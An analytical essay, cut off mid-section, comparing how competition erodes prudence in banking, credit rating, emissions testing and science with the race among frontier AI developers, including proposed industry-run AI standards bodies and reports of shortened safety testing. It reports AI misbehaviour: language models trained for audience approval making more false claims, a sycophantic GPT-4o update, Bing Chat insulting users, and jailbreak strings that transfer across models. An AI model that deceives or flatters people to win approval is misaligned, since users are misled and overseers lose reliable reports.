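Suppose a gamble adds 2 to a bank's expected profit this year but has a 10% chance of ruining the bank. If the bank's future profits (its franchise value) are worth 30, the gamble costs it 3 on average, which is more than the gain of 2, so it stays prudent. If competition cuts the franchise value to 15, the same gamble costs only 1.5 on average, so the bank takes it. The bank gains from gambling whenever its franchise value is below 20.

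Hellmann and his co-authors derive this condition from the way banks compete for deposits. In their model, each dollar of prudent lending returns a, while each dollar of gambling returns b with probability p and much less otherwise. The bank pays depositors r and gives next year's profits a weight of δ relative to this year's. With no capital of its own at stake, it stays prudent only if r is no higher than

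δa + (1 − δ)(a − pb)/(1 − p).

Suppose prudent loans return 8% and a gamble returns 12% if it succeeds, which happens with probability p = 0.9. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, the bank stays prudent as long as it pays depositors no more than 6.2%. If rivals bid the rate up to 7%, its margin on prudent loans falls from 1.8 cents per dollar to 1 cent, and gambling becomes more profitable for the bank. But if failure destroys half the money, the gamble returns only 5.8% on average, compared with 8% from prudent lending.

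Competition for deposits makes this worse. At a deposit rate of 6.2%, a gambling bank expects to earn 5.2 cents on each dollar it attracts, while a prudent one earns 1.8 cents. The gambling bank therefore has more reason to outbid its rivals for depositors.

American deposit insurance always gave banks a reason to gamble, but it worked well for most of 50 years, and serious problems began only in the early 1980s. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, attributed these problems to new competition, which had reduced the value of bank charters (their franchise value). An earlier version, *Deposit insurance, risk, and market power in banking* (1988), describes the sample as 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986. Banks whose market value was high relative to their assets held more capital and paid less to borrow from large, uninsured lenders,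 who apparently considered them safer.

This fits the theory well but doesn't prove it. A well-run bank may be both valuable and safe without one causing the other. The very high interest rates of the early 1980s would also have ruined many mortgage lenders even if they had faced little competition. Later studies of franchise value and risk have had mixed results.

Regulators usually address this with capital requirements, which make owners put more of their own money at risk. If the bank with future profits of 15 also stood to lose more than 5 of its owners' capital, its expected loss from gambling would exceed 2 and it would be prudent again. But capital is expensive, so a requirement also reduces future profits. Suppose the bank had to hold 6 of capital and this cut its future profits from 15 to 8. It would then have 14 to lose instead of 15, so it would have slightly more reason to gamble.

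Hellmann and colleagues therefore favour combining capital requirements with a cap on deposit rates, which stops banks from competing away their profits. The US had such a cap, known as Regulation Q, and abolished it before the savings and loan crisis. Under the cap, savers earned less, and banks competed for them by giving away toasters and opening more branches. Because this kind of remedy works by making firms more profitable, they will also be glad to support it for reasons other than safety.

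### When competition makes banks safer

Boyd and De Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, pointed out that banks compete for borrowers as well as depositors. A bank with little competition charges more for loans. A business that pays 12% interest instead of 7% needs a higher return to make a profit, so it chooses riskier projects and defaults more often. More competition lowers loan rates, which makes borrowers more careful and can make the bank safer.

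Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) combined the two theories in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* Lower loan rates make borrowers safer, but they also reduce the interest from borrowers who repay, which a bank needs to cover its losses on those who don't. A bank that earns 4 cents on each of 100 one-dollar loans can survive about seven defaults that cost it 50 cents each, but only three if it earns 2 cents per loan. In their model, the first few competitors usually make banks safer because borrowers become more careful. Beyond some point, the thinner margins matter more, and each new bank raises the risk of failure.

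In *How Does Competition Affect Bank Risk-Taking?* (2013), Jiménez, Lopez and Saurina tested this U-shaped pattern on Spanish banks from 1988 to 2003, measuring risk by the share of loans that went bad. They found the U shape when they measured competition by market concentration. When they instead measured how far each bank could charge above its costs, banks with more market power over borrowers had fewer bad loans, as the franchise value theory predicts. They found no such effect for deposits. The result depends on the measure of competition, which is a good reason to distrust confident claims in either direction.

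Boyd and De Nicoló's mechanism has no obvious equivalent in AI. Charging customers less for a chatbot doesn't make them use it more carefully, and may make misuse cheaper. But the U shape still suggests that adding a third competitor may have the opposite effect on safety from adding a tenth.

### Lending standards and credit ratings

Bad loans are an outcome. Two studies looked more directly at whether firms lowered their standards when new rivals arrived.

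Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2012), in *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, studied American mortgages between 2000 and 2006, when subprime loans, made to people with weak credit histories, grew from less than a tenth of new mortgages to about a fifth. They used more than 50 million loan applications and data on local economies to compare how often lenders denied applications in different metropolitan areas. Denial rates fell more where lending and house prices had grown faster. They also fell among established lenders when large new lenders entered the area. Standards dropped further where lenders sold more of their loans to investors, who would then bear the losses.

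The most important result here is that established lenders also became more lenient when newcomers entered. A fall in average standards alone wouldn't show that lenders were reacting to rivals, because it could have come entirely from newcomers accepting riskier borrowers. But newcomers probably preferred places where everyone expected house prices to keep rising, so established lenders may have shared that optimism rather than feared losing customers. Dell'Ariccia and his co-authors controlled for local conditions, but they couldn't fully separate the two explanations.

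Credit ratings are estimates of how likely a company is to repay its debts. Moody's and Standard & Poor's had long dominated the market, but a third agency, Fitch, went from issuing about one in ten corporate ratings in 1997 to about one in three a decade later. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) compared the two older agencies' ratings across industries as Fitch's share changed.

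The older agencies gave higher ratings in industries where Fitch had grown more. Moving from an industry where Fitch's share was fairly low (the 25th percentile) to one where it was fairly high (the 75th) raised ratings by between a tenth of a notch and half a notch, where a notch is a single step such as A to A+. That change is small, but the ratings also matched bond yields less closely and predicted defaults less well. Companies pay for their own ratings, so an agency that fears losing a customer has a reason to be generous.

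Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the finding. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that differed in other ways, and once they accounted for this, they found no link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. The mortgage study is therefore stronger evidence that competition erodes standards, though neither study is close to an experiment.

Private auditors of frontier models would be in much the same position as credit rating agencies if developers could choose and pay them, so credit ratings are still the more useful comparison for them. Changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can partly fix the problem. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some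 of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

### An executive who saw the risk

In July 2007, banks were offering loans for company takeovers on very easy terms. Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, was talking about these loans when he told the *Financial Times* that things would get complicated when easy money ran out, but that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance." He said Citigroup was still dancing.

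Two weeks earlier, Prince had asked regulators at a dinner whether they could order the banks not to take all these risks, according to *On the Brink* (2010), the memoir of Henry Paulson, who was then treasury secretary. Prince later told the federal commission investigating the crisis that no bank could withdraw from the business alone, because its staff would leave for banks that stayed in. He seems to have wanted a rule that applied to every bank.

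Prince resigned that November. The government later put $45 billion into Citigroup and guaranteed about $300 billion of its assets. The rescue was large enough to raise concerns about moral hazard, but the takeover loans were not the main reason for it. Citigroup lost much more on mortgage securities, whose risks Prince said he had not understood. An executive also has an interest in blaming competition for his own decisions. JPMorgan cut back on subprime mortgages in 2006 and came through the crisis well enough to buy two failing rivals, so restraint was at least possible. Prince's remark is good evidence that a manager can see a danger and still feel unable to stop, but it doesn't show that he actually was unable to.

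### How far the comparison holds for AI

Like banks, AI developers are likely to share faults. In 2023 Zou and colleagues found that strings of text designed to defeat the safeguards of small open models often also worked on ChatGPT and other commercial chatbots. Choi and colleagues showed that shared faults can make rushing more attractive. Banking adds the concern that a regulator can't easily take every developer's models off the market for the same fault when millions of businesses depend on them. A developer that follows common practice may also more easily persuade a court that it behaved reasonably.

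The problem of losses larger than a firm's assets is worse in AI than in banking. In 2022 the International Monetary Fund estimated that the Covid-19 pandemic would cost the world nearly $14 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024. Anthropic's stock market value in November 2026 was $1.3 trillion. If someone used its model to start a comparable pandemic, the company could cover less than a tenth of the cost, even if its shares kept their value.

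It is harder to judge whether AI developers expect to be rescued. A government saves a bank because its collapse would hurt depositors and other banks. It would have less reason to save an AI developer whose product had just caused a disaster, and voters might be furious if it did. But a government that sees AI as a contest with China might not want to lose a leading developer. It could help without paying anyone, by limiting lawsuits or letting the company keep selling its product. AI developers may therefore expect leniency more than money. I know of no evidence on how much this expectation affects their decisions.

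Franchise value also works differently in AI. In theory, expected future profits make a bank careful because prudence lets it keep them. OpenAI and Anthropic expect enormous future profits too, but a cautious AI developer may lose them to a faster rival, so high expected profits encourage caution only if a disaster threatens them more than a delay does. Suppose releasing early carries a 2% chance of ruining a developer, and waiting carries a 5% chance of falling behind for good. Releasing early then puts less of the developer's expected profits at risk, and the larger those profits are, the more it gains by rushing.

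Regulators would also struggle to copy capital requirements for AI developers. A bank's supervisor can use many years of defaults on similar loans to estimate the losses in a bad year, and the loss on a mortgage can't be much larger than the loan. Nobody has a comparable record for AI-assisted cyberattacks, let alone for a model that escapes human control, or can say how much capital a developer should hold. Capital also protects a bank's creditors by absorbing financial losses, but it couldn't reverse deaths caused by an AI system.

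Whether AI investment threatens the financial system is a separate question from whether AI models are safe. Developers and their suppliers have borrowed heavily to build data centres, and lenders could lose a lot if revenue disappoints, even if the models are safe. A company with no debt could also release a dangerous model.

### A minimum for every bank

If one country makes its banks hold more capital, they may lose business to banks elsewhere. In 1988 the central banks of the leading industrial countries agreed on a common minimum in the first Basel accord. Banks had to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The accord has no legal force of its own, so each country writes it into national rules. It resembles a promise by Alder and Birch to test until summer, except that supervisors in each country check that banks comply.

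The accord's history shows how a common minimum can go wrong. Banks moved towards assets that the rules treated as safer than they were. The second accord, in 2004, let large banks use their own models to estimate some of their risks. In June 2007 the British bank Northern Rock won approval to use this method, and in July it announced a higher dividend because it now needed less capital. In September its depositors queued to withdraw their money. The bank had relied on short-term borrowing, a danger that the capital rules barely covered. The third accord, agreed after the crisis, raised the minimum and added rules on ready cash.

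Hellmann and colleagues add that a single minimum capital requirement doesn't suit every country, because banks that face stronger competition or have more chances to gamble need more capital to stay prudent. An AI standard would have a similar problem, since a month of testing might be plenty for a small update and far too little for a new kind of agent. But even a crude minimum reduces the least careful firm's advantage if that firm must comply.

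### An industry-funded supervisor for AI

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, asked the US to set up a standards body to do the checking, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). He wrote that developers were "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" and that their models were advancing faster than anyone's understanding of them.

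FINRA oversees American brokerage firms, which fund it. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) notes that a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine them or expel them from the business.

Under Hassabis's plan, the AI body would set benchmarks to determine which models count as frontier models. At first, developers would voluntarily share these models up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of deception. Once the tests proved reliable, any frontier model, open or closed and wherever it came from, would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the US. The body would update the tests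 perhaps every quarter and eventually write its own tests, which developers could not see in advance. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown.

The compulsory stage matters most for the race because, while sharing is voluntary, Alder can gain customers by skipping the 30 days that Birch accepts. But models below the benchmark would be exempt, so a developer might try to keep a dangerous model just under it, much as banks moved into assets with low capital charges.

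Hassabis wants industry to provide most of the money so that the body can afford computing power and skilled staff. The history of banking supports his concern about staff. Hellmann and colleagues describe how private salaries in Thailand and elsewhere rose so fast during financial liberalization that central banks lost many of their best people, just as supervision was becoming harder. CAISI has to recruit from the same small group of experts as companies that spend billions.

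### From a federal plan to a private one

Hassabis hoped the watchdog he proposed would be running by the end of the year and said other lab leaders broadly agreed, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was soon considering an independent regulator that would vet models with help from industry. Officials drafted an executive order to create one, but the order had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* (2026).

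Rival companies had opposed the idea. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, also objected publicly. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further, according to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

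On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body. By the end of the month, the companies had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would write rules for pre-release tests and incident reports, and decide which outside auditors are qualified. But Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the body would have no government oversight and that the companies had not said how it would enforce anything.

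The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself or leave testing to CAISI. It had considered prominent outsiders for senior posts, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not yet approached everyone on its list. 李 reports that the first round of assessments would probably not include Meta and many developers of open models. At the end of November, OpenAI's leaders were still calling for common safety standards.

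### Who would control it?

A regulator is captured when it serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the largest companies writing them. Gomez has a commercial interest, since strict tests could cost a smaller developer relatively more. But his worry is reasonable, because the three companies could set standards that they already meet and that newcomers would find expensive.

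FINRA's record is mixed. In 2009, a committee FINRA had appointed found that FINRA had failed to properly investigate repeated warnings about Allen Stanford, a financier who ran a fraud worth about $7 billion. But the SEC, a public agency, also missed the fraud for years, so public control would not have been enough to catch it. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they examined.

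The AI authority would be easier to capture than FINRA because it would lack two of FINRA's protections. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no three of them provide most of its money or could shut it down by leaving. It also answers to the SEC, which must approve most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, similarly concludes from finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

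Outside testing also does little unless someone has to act on the results. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, says finance and aviation have shown the limits of third-party assessment "time and again". She wants agreed ways of measuring risk, a duty to fix the faults testers find, and clear responsibility for fixing them.

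*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing independent examiners inside AI companies, as the government does at the largest banks, and having federal agencies define levels of hazard with safeguards for each. Examiners on site could see decisions that a 30-day review before release would miss, including how a company uses a model internally. But they might come to adopt the company's point of view, as the New York supervisors did, so they would need managers outside the company who were willing to overrule them.

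A private authority could still be useful before Congress acts. Shared rules for reporting incidents would help each developer learn from the others' failures, and common tests would make it easier to see who was neglecting safety. But as long as Meta can stay out and members can leave, the authority can't assure a careful developer that its rivals will wait.

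## Do people, models and scientists cut corners when they compete?

The places and industries where lenders and rating agencies faced new rivals also differed from others in other ways, so it is hard to say how much of their leniency came from competition. Some studies of other groups isolate the effect of competition better, though none of them looks at a frontier developer. In these studies, scientists and volunteers in a game could gain by finishing first, while vehicle inspectors and language models could gain by pleasing someone.

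### Racing to finish first

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, and teams usually keep their progress secret. Once a team has usable results, it can publish them or spend longer improving them and risk another team publishing first. A developer with a trained model faces much the same choice.

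*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied this choice using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures. The archive records when each team collected its data and when it submitted its structure. It also scores how well each structure fits the experimental data, which measures the structure's quality separately from its importance.

They first estimated how promising each project had looked at the start by predicting its citations from facts such as the organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of promise with projects at the 10th. The promising projects were 3.8 percentage points more likely to involve a race between teams, up from about 6%. Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner than the less promising projects, which took about 1.8 years. The structures they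 produced were also 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, which on a bell curve is a drop from the middle of the ranking to about the 24th percentile.

Adjusting for the size of the molecule shrank the quality gap by only about a tenth, which suggests that the gap doesn't exist simply because promising proteins are harder to solve. Individual lead scientists also did worse work on promising projects than on their others, so the gap can't be explained just by careless scientists choosing popular topics.

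The best evidence comes from structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they had much less reason to fear losing a race. As projects became more promising, the quality of their structures fell less steeply than other scientists' did, whereas it should have fallen just as steeply if difficulty explained the pattern. They also spent slightly longer on promising projects. These groups tended to work on smaller and less studied proteins, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it makes a causal effect of competition quite likely. In a survey experiment across several sciences, researchers who were told a project was very competitive expected to work faster and run fewer quality checks.

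The reward for winning was modest. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) estimates that teams that lose a race receive 21% fewer citations and publish less often in top journals. If citations are treated as market share, the winner holds about 56%, which is below the 63% at which rushing became possible in the example from Choi and colleagues. Scientists may rush for such a small reward because they lose almost nothing by publishing a mediocre structure.

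A mediocre protein structure also does limited harm. Other teams later recovered most of the lost quality by redoing the work, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI developer can also fix a model, but it can't undo what people did with the model before the fix.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned the AI race into a game. Their main analysis covers 338 people, recruited online and matched in pairs, who each ran an imaginary technology company. Each round, players chose either Safe development, which moved their company one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and also paid more straight away. After the fifth round, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

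A winner who had played Unsafe could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, and the winner's actual chance was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds they had played Unsafe. A winner who played Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60% maximum therefore faced a 30% risk.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered predictions that people would play Safe more often under the 90% maximum than under the 60% one, and that a person's general taste for risk would predict their choices. But players chose Unsafe 56% of the time under either maximum, and the gambles they had picked in an earlier task did not predict how they played. The researchers later added the 10% version, in which players chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

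Greater danger may have deterred so few people because the rules let a player earn much more by being very slightly less careful than a careful rival. Suppose Alder and Birch play nine rounds, the expected length, and Birch always plays Safe. If Alder does the same, they split the prize and Alder earns 59 points. If Alder plays Unsafe once, it wins the whole prize. Even under the 90% maximum, that choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback, and Alder's expected earnings rise to about 99 points.

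After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to match each other. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled if the opponent had just chosen it. In another analysis, which accounted for some pairs playing Unsafe more often than others overall, the effect was smaller and just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

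The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the p-value was 0.048 in one version of the analysis and 0.113 in another. In a simpler version, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. The experiment barely supports the idea that those who are behind take more risks, though the idea is plausible and deserves another experiment.

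The experiment also can't show that competition made anyone less careful, because nobody played without a rival and the reward for beating that rival never changed. The risk fell only on the player who took it, while much of the harm from AI falls on outsiders. Players also saw each other's choices after every round, whereas a developer rarely knows how thoroughly a rival has tested. If developers do match what they can see, one company's visible shortcuts or restraint could spread to the others.

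### Pleasing the customer

In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions at a price the government fixes. A driver whose car fails may have to pay for repairs, while most of the pollution from a car that wrongly passes harms other people, so many drivers want a lenient test. Garages have good reason to give them one, because a loyal customer with an older car can be worth more than $2,000 a year in servicing and repairs. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

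*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million of these tests from 2007 to 2010. A garage's pass rate was 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points higher for each additional rival within 0.2 miles. Since about 93% of cars passed, each extra rival was associated with passing roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

The effect is tiny, but it fits the pattern one would expect if garages feared losing customers. Stations that tested only their owner's vehicles, such as police cars, were not significantly more lenient when more garages were nearby. Newly opened garages, which badly needed customers, responded about four times as strongly to competition as established ones. Competition made no clear difference to how garages treated luxury cars, whose owners shop around less. Bennett and colleagues do not call the result definitively causal, because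 they could not control where garages opened.

Chile provides a stronger test, because its government decides when a local inspection market gets another firm. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) used over 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old to track the same vehicles and firms before and after new firms entered. A new competitor raised the pass rate at existing firms by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate on the smog test alone rose by about 5 points from 90%, so firms failed about half as many cars on that test as before. The increase began at least two quarters before the rival opened, apparently because firms wanted a reputation for easy passes by the time drivers had a choice.

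Air pollution rose by about 20% in markets where a competitor entered. Extra traffic may explain some of this surprisingly large increase, since the government mostly added firms where the number of vehicles was growing. Barahona and his co-authors found no effect on road accidents.

The effect in Chile was largest when a monopoly ended, and further rivals added little. This may explain the tiny effect in New York, where most drivers already had several garages to choose from. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many competing firms, they found almost no effect there either. In AI, too, if the leading developers already feel strong pressure from one another, one more rival may change little, and researchers who study its arrival could wrongly conclude that competition doesn't matter.

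In their model of a market with two firms, either both test honestly or both pass cars that should fail. Both would be better off testing honestly, since they would share the same drivers either way and wouldn't risk their licences. The Chilean firms became lenient anyway, much as Alder and Birch both release early when each fears that the other will.

Carmakers have also cheated on emissions. Volkswagen installed devices that detected when a car was being tested and changed how it ran. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that linked fiercer competition to more cheating of this kind. The study measured competition by a carmaker's market share and by the number of similar models buyers could choose instead.

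These garages, like the rating agencies, resemble the outside evaluators that AI developers pay. But developers also have customers who want leniency. A business may prefer a model with looser safeguards if its current one refuses harmless requests, and if those safeguards let through a criminal's request, someone else will suffer.

A model can also learn to please people by being less truthful. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Each model wrote two versions of each message, and an audience of 20 people simulated by another AI model chose between them. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons.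 A separate AI model compared new messages with the original facts and flagged false or misleading claims.

These results are for the second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained self, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task | Model | Gain (percentage points) | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
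| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False or misleading claims became more common in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. Populist rhetoric also increased in both models' campaign statements, by two to three percentage points. Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons.

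Most of the increases are small, however. For Qwen's sales pitches, the change is about four of 1,024 test messages. The paper's abstract makes the link between success and dishonesty look more consistent than it is, because for elections it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. In the table, Qwen became less honest about products while selling hardly any more of them, and Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate. Only Qwen's social media posts show both a large gain and a large harm.

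The experiment is also weak evidence about rivalry between companies. Both versions of each message came from the same model, and El and Zou never changed the number of competitors. A monopolist that wanted to sell more could train its model the same way. The experiment tests the effect of training for approval, and competition matters only if it makes companies do more of that training or check the results less. Developers of much larger models do use approval feedback in training. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that was too flattering, and partly blamed training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

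### When care earns nothing

Those who rewarded the scientists, inspectors and models could not easily see that quality had suffered. El and Zou's simulated shoppers read the pitches but not the product descriptions, so they couldn't know that the model had made up the detail that a phone or watch case was "silicone". A journal editor may be unable to judge a protein structure, and a state agency can't repeat millions of emissions tests. The volunteers' game was different because it had no buyer and both players saw every choice. But its rules also rewarded speed, and the only benefit of care was a lower chance of a setback.

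Making quality visible may not be enough to stop people from cutting corners. Anyone can look up a structure's scores in the Protein Data Bank, yet scientists still rushed, presumably because most of the credit went to whoever was first. If New York drivers had known which garages were lenient, they would probably have chosen those. Likewise, a detailed system card will do little to slow a developer unless customers, investors or a regulator act on what it reports.

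Dafoe's concern about precautions that buyers do not reward applies to tests for dangerous capabilities. Customers can't tell whether an AI developer spent two weeks or six testing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and few would choose a different model if they knew. These studies therefore give more reason to worry about tests for rare, severe harms than about everyday reliability.

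The New York data also suggest that making tests harder to fake might help. A garage could hide a fault by erasing the error codes in a car's computer, but this left some of the computer's self-checks incomplete until someone had driven the car for a while. The rules allowed two incomplete checks for cars from 1996 to 2000 and only one for newer cars, so the trick was harder to use on newer cars. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. The same garages tested both groups and faced the same rivals, so the difference probably came from how easily they could fake the result.

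## Has competition shortened testing and hurried releases at AI developers?

Nobody can run experiments on frontier developers such as OpenAI or Google, so the evidence comes from launch dates, leaks, court filings and the companies' own accounts. Launch dates alone are weak evidence of rushing, because a developer that releases a model a week after its rival may have chosen that week months earlier.

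To show that competition led a developer to shorten testing or hurry a release, one would want evidence that a rival acted shortly before, and documents or testimony citing the rival's action as the reason. One would also want evidence that the developer departed from its normal practice, such as by skipping a review it usually holds. Finally, no other explanation should fit better, such as new tools that run the same tests faster.

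### Bing Chat and Bard

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google declared a "code red", and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that the chatbot could threaten the future of Search (Goldman, 2025). Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023. Microsoft unveiled Bing Chat the next day, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance.

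Bing Chat insulted some users and urged a *New York Times* columnist to leave his wife. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions. Google opened Bard to the public in March. Bloomberg reported in April that an employee who tried Bard shortly before the launch had asked the company not to release it. It also reported that Google's head of AI governance had overruled her staff's finding that Bard wasn't ready. Google replied that senior leaders had approved a limited, experimental launch.

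Bard meets the test well. Google had demonstrated an earlier chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but let very few people use it. Launching Bard within four months of ChatGPT was a sharp change, and ChatGPT is the best explanation for it. The known harm was mostly to the two companies' reputations.

### GPT-4o

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week. An employee told the paper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the team that ran the tests agreed that the time was short but said it was enough. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

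Plaintiffs have since repeated this account. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, alleged in August 2025 that Sam Altman had moved up the launch to compete with Google, a change that "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times (2025)). MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) describes seven more suits that November alleging a premature release. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) contain nearly identical claims.

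Florida also sued, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. But its footnotes for the testing period cite mostly press articles from 2024, and several of the filings quote the same employee about the same party, so together they are closer to one source than to a dozen.

The case that competition shortened GPT-4o's testing is still fairly strong. Google's conference gave OpenAI a reason to fix the release date, and one week of testing was far less than the months it had spent on GPT-4. The claim that OpenAI fixed the date before it had the test results suggests haste. The date alone is weaker evidence, because a company might choose the day before a rival's event just for publicity, without shortening any test. OpenAI did hold back GPT-4o's new voice feature, and in June it postponed the feature again,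 partly to improve how the model refused certain content. The pressure to beat Google therefore did not rush out every feature of the model.

The link Florida draws between the missing weeks of testing and later deaths is much weaker. The hurried tests looked for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. More weeks of those tests would not have shown how the model responds to a suicidal teenager over several months, although a team with more time might have thought to test for that.

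### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to test its newest models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers of GPT-4 had six months, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities had come to light only after two months. A current tester called the new schedule "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

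The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two complaints about the quality of OpenAI's testing. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning models, or training them further on specialised data, to see how much they could help someone make a biological weapon, since a model that seems harmless at first may become dangerous with the right training. According to the newspaper's sources, it had done this only with older, less capable models. The other complaint was that OpenAI tested checkpoints, versions of a model saved before its developers have finished work on it, and then released slightly different versions.

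OpenAI agreed that testing took less time but attributed this to automation. It called the checkpoints nearly identical to the final models and pointed out that no rule requires fine-tuning tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

The comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates the cut in testing time. OpenAI spent part of those six months training GPT-4 to behave better rather than testing it. GPT-4 was also a bigger step from its predecessor than o3, the model OpenAI was about to release. But OpenAI had warned early in 2025 that its models were close to helping novices make known biological threats. That made it a poor time to leave out the fine-tuning test, and automation doesn't explain the omission.

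METR, an independent group that tested o3, also wrote that it had done its testing in a relatively short time, so there is good evidence that testing periods shrank. The evidence about the motive is weaker. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had also surprised the industry that January. The sources were in a position to know OpenAI's motive, but no public document confirms what they said.

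### The update that flattered people

Later that month OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through. ("Sycophancy" is the field's word for this behaviour.)

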